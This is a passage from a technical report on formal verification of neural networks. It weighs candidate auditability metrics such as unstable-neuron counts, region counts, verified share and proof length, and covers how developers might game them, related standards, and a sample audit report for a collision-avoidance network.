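| VGG16 | Convolutional | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | An image keeps its class |

Other benchmarks covered the stability of controllers, limits on power grids, and whether a machine part's predicted lifetime falls as the part wears, but none contained a language model.

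Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. Some of the VGG16 queries change a single pixel, and the image generators have only five inputs. The ViT benchmark is a better guide to transformers because every pixel can change, and its designers had to simplify the models a great deal. The two networks have two and three layers, with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers also replaced the usual normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it then divides by constants. Only two of the seven ranked verifiers, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, entered this benchmark.

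On a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, Zhou and colleagues proved 61% of the properties with clipping and 59% without it. Clipping also halved the average proof time, from 22 to 11 seconds. The images were hard because the benchmark's designers had removed those that a simple method could prove and nearly all those that an attack could break. On the competition's CIFAR-100 networks, which have up to 50 times as many parameters, the best version of the same verifier proved 65.5%. The two benchmarks aren't equally hard, but the comparison suggests that attention makes a network of a given size harder to verify.

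The largest model in Golden's study has about 900,000 times as many parameters as that vision transformer. In January 2026, the organisers of the VNN-COMP competition cited robots controlled by vision-language-action models as one reason to work on verification, but the 2025 benchmarks included no such models.

### Which substitutes have faced a test?

Only Troxell and colleagues' substitutes, the slope-based unstable fraction and local-region complexity, have been compared directly with verification outcomes, and that comparison hardly covers transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT solved all 35 attention queries, PyRAT solved the 17 with softmax attention, and the remaining verifiers did not support attention. Because no verifier that could run these queries timed out, the results can't show whether either measure predicts timeouts.

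The same study includes 22 queries on polynomial networks, whose smooth activation functions are powers of z. α,β-CROWN solved 16 of these and NeuralSAT solved 11, so the queries varied in difficulty. But Troxell and colleagues scored their measures on all the benchmarks together, and most of those use ReLU, so a measure could do well overall and still fail on smooth networks.

GenBaB's results are better evidence about verification time because they come from trained transformers, but they evaluate a splitting method, not a measure an auditor could compute beforehand. No published study seems to have tested attention order, activation sparsity or expert routing against verification time or interpretability. Of the substitutes discussed here, only Golden's map has been applied to models as large as those in deployment, and the evidence that it is useful consists of a few readable examples.

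## Could either measure serve as an auditability metric?

Neither the number of linear regions nor the share of stable neurons can serve as an auditability metric on its own. Counting regions can take as much computation as the audit itself, and a developer can raise the stable share without changing what the network does. The number of unstable neurons is harder to manipulate and useful as supporting evidence. A record of what a verifier could and could not settle within a fixed time is better because it measures the audit directly.

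### Five tests

A good metric of auditability should meet five conditions:

1. It costs much less to compute than the audit itself.
2. It predicts how much effort the audit will take.
3. Its values mean the same thing for small and large networks.
4. It stays the same when someone rewrites the network without changing its function.
5. It keeps its meaning once developers train for it.

The fourth condition needs a qualification. Some rewrites make a network harder to check without changing its function, such as replacing a stable neuron with two unstable ones that together compute the same thing. An auditability metric should change under such rewrites, but stay the same when a rewrite affects neither the function nor the work of checking it.

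Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, so an auditor can count stable and unstable neurons on thousands of boxes. But counting linear regions exactly over the whole input space is feasible only for very small networks, and sampling gives only a lower bound.

In the earlier comparisons of trained networks, the number of unstable neurons is the best of these measures for predicting total verification time, and it does so moderately well. The share of stable neurons is informative mainly when comparing networks with the same architecture, and exact region counts are available too late to predict anything.

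The number of unstable neurons has a more consistent meaning across networks of different sizes than the stable share does. Troxell and colleagues replaced the count with a fraction to compare such networks, but the developer chooses the number of neurons and so controls the denominator. In any ReLU network, 500 unstable neurons allow at most 2⁵⁰⁰ cases, although each case takes longer to bound in a larger network. Region counts over the whole input space mostly reflect the number of neurons and inputs, so comparing them across sizes largely means comparing architectures.

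### Padding a network

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, of which 500 are stable on a given box, so its stable share is 50%. The developer then adds 1,000 neurons with incoming weights of zero and a bias of −1. Their pre-activation is always −1, so they are always off and contribute nothing to the output. The stable share rises to 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%, but the network still computes the same function and has the same 500 unstable neurons. Adding 9,000 of these neurons would raise the share to 95%, and adding 49,000 would raise it to 99%.

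An auditor would notice neurons without incoming weights, but the developer can disguise them with ordinary-looking weights. If every input lies between 0 and 1, a first-layer neuron is always off when its bias is below minus the sum of its positive weights. The auditor can still find these neurons by computing interval bounds over the whole input range, then delete them before counting.

Neurons that switch on only in a remote part of the input range are harder to exclude, because they are off in every tested box but not across the whole range. The developer can give them outgoing weights that are zero or so small that they barely affect the network's output.

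The next table compares several definitions under three rewrites of the original network. "Duplicates" means replacing each unstable neuron with two identical copies, each with its outgoing weights halved. We assume 100 of the 500 stable neurons are stable over the whole input range.

| Definition | Original | 1,000 neurons always off | 1,000 neurons off in the box only | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
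| Stable share | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| Stable share without neurons that are stable everywhere | 44% | 44% | 74% | 29% |
| Unstable neurons | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Unstable neurons with different boundaries | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Activation regions in the box | same | same | same | same |
| Total weighted gap | same | same | same | same |

Neither kind of padding lowers the unstable count. Duplicating neurons doubles it, but a developer who wants a low count has no reason to do that. The auditor can also merge neurons that switch at the same boundary, although this would miss copies whose boundaries are slightly tilted.

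The total weighted gap avoids that problem. It is the sum, over all unstable neurons, of the linear relaxation's largest error times the size of the neuron's effect on the output. In the three-neuron network, neuron B has a gap of 0.1 on the box of radius 0.2 around 0.5, and its outgoing weight is −2, so the total is 0.2. The total stays at 0.2 if B is replaced by two copies with outgoing weights of −1, which contribute 0.1 each, or if B's incoming weight and bias are doubled and its outgoing weight is halved.

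In a deep network, the auditor would have to bound each neuron's effect on the output. No published study seems to have tested such a total against verification time, but Han and Kim successfully used a similar product to choose which neurons to graft, which offers some support.

Padding matters more to an auditor who can't see the weights. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) considers an auditor who knows a transformer's architecture and must confirm its function from labelled examples alone. For some functions, the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially with the input length, but it can grow exponentially if the architecture has one more attention head and slightly wider internal vectors. The examples must then rule out every other function the larger architecture could compute. An auditor with the weights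 can avoid this problem by checking what the extra head does.

### When developers train for the metric

Training for stability is a legitimate way to improve the measure. Xiao and colleagues penalized unstable neurons during training, which also made the networks faster to verify, so they became more auditable as well as more stable.

Han and Kim's most stable MNIST network had a lower verified share than a less stable one because it was less robust. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same output for every input can have no unstable neurons. An auditor should therefore read any stability figure alongside the network's accuracy.

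A developer who chooses the box radius can get a good score more easily by making it small. Unless an input lies exactly on a boundary, every neuron is stable within a small enough box around it, so the developer can report a stable share of 100% for almost any network. The auditor therefore has to set the boxes, based on what could happen in use.

Developers can defeat a region count by replacing ReLU with a close, smooth approximation. This can remove all the network's linear regions while leaving its behaviour almost unchanged.

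### Measuring the audit itself

The verified share is the most direct alternative. Always-off neurons barely affect it, since the verifier sets them to zero before it starts searching. It also keeps its meaning better than a neuron count does when developers optimise for it. A sound verifier proves only true properties, so a developer can raise the share only by making more properties provable.

Computing this share requires carrying out the audit, but auditing a sample of the queries is often enough. An estimate from 400 randomly chosen queries is usually within five percentage points of the share for the full set.

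The result depends heavily on the verifier. In work on predicting timeouts, Kaulen and colleagues ran three verifiers on the same queries with the same ten-minute limit. The percentages below include both proofs and counterexamples.

| Network | Queries | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully connected | 960 | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| Large, convolutional | 929 | 99% | 93% | 91% |

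The two networks look almost equally easy to audit with α,β-CROWN, but the convolutional network looks twice as easy with Oval. No verifier is best on every kind of network. Among the five that Troxell and colleagues tested, PyRAT solved the most queries on a set of fully connected networks, 47 out of 90, but only 8 out of 30 on a set of convolutional ones. Marabou solved 38 of the fully connected queries and 20 of the convolutional ones.

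Verifiers can also be wrong. Troxell and colleagues found a bug in a popular one. When a property could be violated in several ways, the program checked each in turn but appeared to return only the last result, so it could report the property as proved after finding that an earlier violation was possible. The developers have fixed the bug. An auditor can guard against such errors by including queries whose answers are already known.

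For undecided queries, the gap between bounds and attacks still shows how precisely the smallest margin in the box is known. The verifier proves a lower limit on that margin, and the smallest margin an attack finds is an upper limit. In the three-neuron example with a threshold of 4, the crude bound leaves a gap of 0.4, and the better relaxation closes it.

Loose bounds and weak attacks both widen the gap, so poor tools can make a network look harder to audit than it is, but not easier. But the gap depends on the scale of the outputs, so multiplying all the scores by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any prediction. Troxell and colleagues' relative gap doesn't depend on scale, though it becomes very large when the smallest sampled margin is close to zero.

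*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the same idea to interpretation. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a second network to imitate one of its layers using a small number of active features. They label the features and treat the labels as a description of what the model is doing, which only works if the imitation is accurate.

Ladner and Althoff bounded the largest difference between a layer and its imitation over sets of activations that covered different wordings of a sentence. They used attacks to find a lower limit and a verifier to find an upper one. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the imitations are worse there, and loose bounds can't fully explain the rise in the upper limit. For one layer, retraining the imitation with a loss based on the verifier's bounds lowered the upper limit by about 90%.

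They also show how a simpler score, based on whether the same features stay active when someone rewords a sentence, could mislead an auditor. An imitation with large biases could score perfectly by keeping the same harmless features active for every input. Like padding, these features would raise the score but have no bearing on the model's behaviour, so they would reveal nothing about the model.

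Even with the retrained imitation, the verifier could guarantee only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features across the other wordings. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings. The method checks each layer separately, using sets built from sample activations, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

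### Sparse weights and short descriptions

Counting nonzero weights requires neither a verifier nor an input box. The evidence for making networks readable is also strongest for sparse weights, which can speed up verification too.

Sparsity measured as a percentage has the same flaw as the stable share, because adding neurons with zero weights raises it. Adding them doesn't change the number of nonzero weights. But that number describes the whole network, so it is the same for a query with a wide margin as for one with a narrow margin. Two networks with the same number of nonzero weights can also differ greatly in how tight their bounds are.

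*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by both its faithfulness and its description length, the amount of information needed to write it down. Description length applies to any kind of model, including transformers. However, the paper acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity, which human readers don't have. A person can take much more time to work through a short formula than a longer explanation in simple steps.

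### Compact proofs

Proof length connects interpretation with verification. In Gross and colleagues' experiments with tiny transformers that output the largest of four numbers, each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy is never below this bound. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs, and its tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy.

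The longest proof runs the model on every input and gives a perfectly tight guarantee, while the shortest is a program that always returns zero, which guarantees nothing. Understanding the model makes it possible to find useful proofs between these trivial extremes.

The inputs are numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The model works by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number it attends to. The medium-length proof uses a convexity argument to show that if the model answers correctly on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the original sequence. The number of cases then grows with 64³, about 262,000, instead of 64⁴.

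Shorter proofs use more of the interpretation. The model's attention scores depend almost entirely on one pattern, which represents the size of a number and is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. The program can calculate the effect of this pattern and use a worst-case bound that takes little compute for the rest.

A better understanding can also tighten a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose a program has to find a lower bound for y + (−y), where y lies between 0 and 10. If it minimizes each term separately, it adds 0 and −10 and returns −10, although the sum is always 0. If it accounts for both terms depending on the same y before taking the worst case, it returns 0. Gross and colleagues used a correction of this kind in proofs of about 2²¹ operations, which raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.35 to 0.70.

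They also estimated how much of the model each proof left unexplained, by counting the free parameters an examiner would still have to fill in. The count was about 2³⁰ for the exhaustive check, 2¹⁴ for the medium-length proof and 2¹² to 2¹³ for the shortest ones. These counts give some support for using proof length as a measure of understanding.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations of how a network works. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from those explanations alone. With their own explanation, they could get a guarantee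 in a third of the time it takes to try all 14,400 input pairs. For 45% of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95%.

Their method would be valuable in an audit because the checking program must return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives. A false explanation can loosen the bound but can't make it invalid, so an auditor could use the developer's explanation without trusting it.

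In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a ReLU layer inside small transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had confirmed what the layer does by running it on every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate the area under it, as in numerical integration. This let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters.

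The result weakens the case for using region counts to measure interpretability. The layer is understandable because its weights follow a pattern, not because it has few regions. Adding neurons that switch at more closely spaced points would create more regions, but it would also make the rectangles thinner and the explanation more accurate.

Proof length also has a serious weakness as a metric, because nobody knows how to find the shortest proof. A long proof may mean only that the prover lacked a good idea. Someone also has to write a new kind of proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the proofs using a crosscoder, a network that describes many layers of a model with one set of features. The error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound, multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify a difference, plus the new error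 at that layer. If each layer can double a difference, an early error can grow 1,024-fold over ten layers. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were meaningful within a single feedforward layer but not for the whole model.

*BlockCert* (2025) combines errors in a similar way for a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It measures the errors on sample inputs and claims no formal guarantee for all possible inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and verifier-based circuit searches are both still limited to small models.

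### What standards and regulators require

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers the use of formal methods for this assessment. In the standard, "stability" means the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, not whether individual neurons switch.

The three-neuron network with a threshold of 4 can be stable in either sense without being stable in the other. On the box of radius 0.2 around 0.5, neuron B is unstable, but the prediction never changes. On the box of the same radius around 0.25, all three neurons are stable, but the output ranges from 3.6 to 4.4, so the prediction changes. A high share of stable neurons therefore doesn't establish that a network meets the standard's stability criterion.

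The standard requires a stability criterion to establish that the expected property holds throughout a domain, not just for a set of examples. The criterion must define the domain, the output values and the property. Developers may use it to compare networks only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective for each. An ISO/IEC draft of the standard's next part also defines stability in terms of unchanged output.

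The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2). Its learning assurance process covers how developers build and check the machine-learning part of a system, including how they define the conditions it should operate in. The guidance sets objectives but lets developers choose their tools and methods. Neuron stability could help a developer argue that formal verification is practical for a particular network, but it would not show that the network behaves correctly.

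In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to specific areas of aviation.

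Broader definitions of auditability, such as the one by Verma and colleagues, mostly concern records that no measurement of the weights can supply.

### A report for a small safety-critical network

An auditor can write a much stronger report on a small network than on a large one. For example, suppose a collision-avoidance network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. If the auditor divides the permitted range of each input into ten parts, the resulting 100,000 boxes cover every permitted input. The results then apply to the whole operating range, not just to the neighbourhoods of test examples. The figures in this sample report are invented.

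| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | The exact file in use, with its accuracy on ordinary test cases |
| Property | The network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft |
| Input boxes | 100,000, chosen by the auditor, covering the full operating range |
| Unstable neurons by layer, linear bounds | 2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 12 (average total 45) |
| Unstable neurons by layer, interval bounds | 2, 6, 13, 20, 27, 32 (average total 100) |
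| Verifier | Name, version, settings and hardware |
| Time limit | 10 seconds per box |
| Proved | 98,600 boxes (98.6%) |
| Counterexample found | 150 boxes (0.15%) |
| Undecided | 1,250 boxes (1.25%), with the gap between bounds and attacks for each |
| Checks on the verifier | Results on queries with known answers, and a second verifier on a sample of boxes |

The report gives the number of unstable neurons for each layer because a total can obscure where the bounds become loose. In the first layer, where interval bounds are exact, the count is two with either interval or linear bounds. In the last layer, it is 32 with interval bounds and 12 with linear bounds, so at least 20 of those 32 neurons are actually stable. Judged by the interval counts alone, the network would seem much harder to verify than it is.

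The auditor should run each counterexample through the software that the aircraft will use. In Troxell and colleagues' tests on networks that were robust by design, three of the five verifiers reported eight counterexamples in total, all false. A confirmed counterexample means the property fails, however high the verified share is.

The auditor can split each undecided box into 32 smaller ones by halving the range of every input. More neurons are usually stable on the smaller boxes. Splitting 1,250 boxes creates 40,000 new queries, which take at most about 111 hours on one machine with the same time limit. The auditor should start with the boxes where the first bound on the output is worst or where an attack came closest to a violation, because the number of unstable neurons poorly predicted which queries on a single network would time out.
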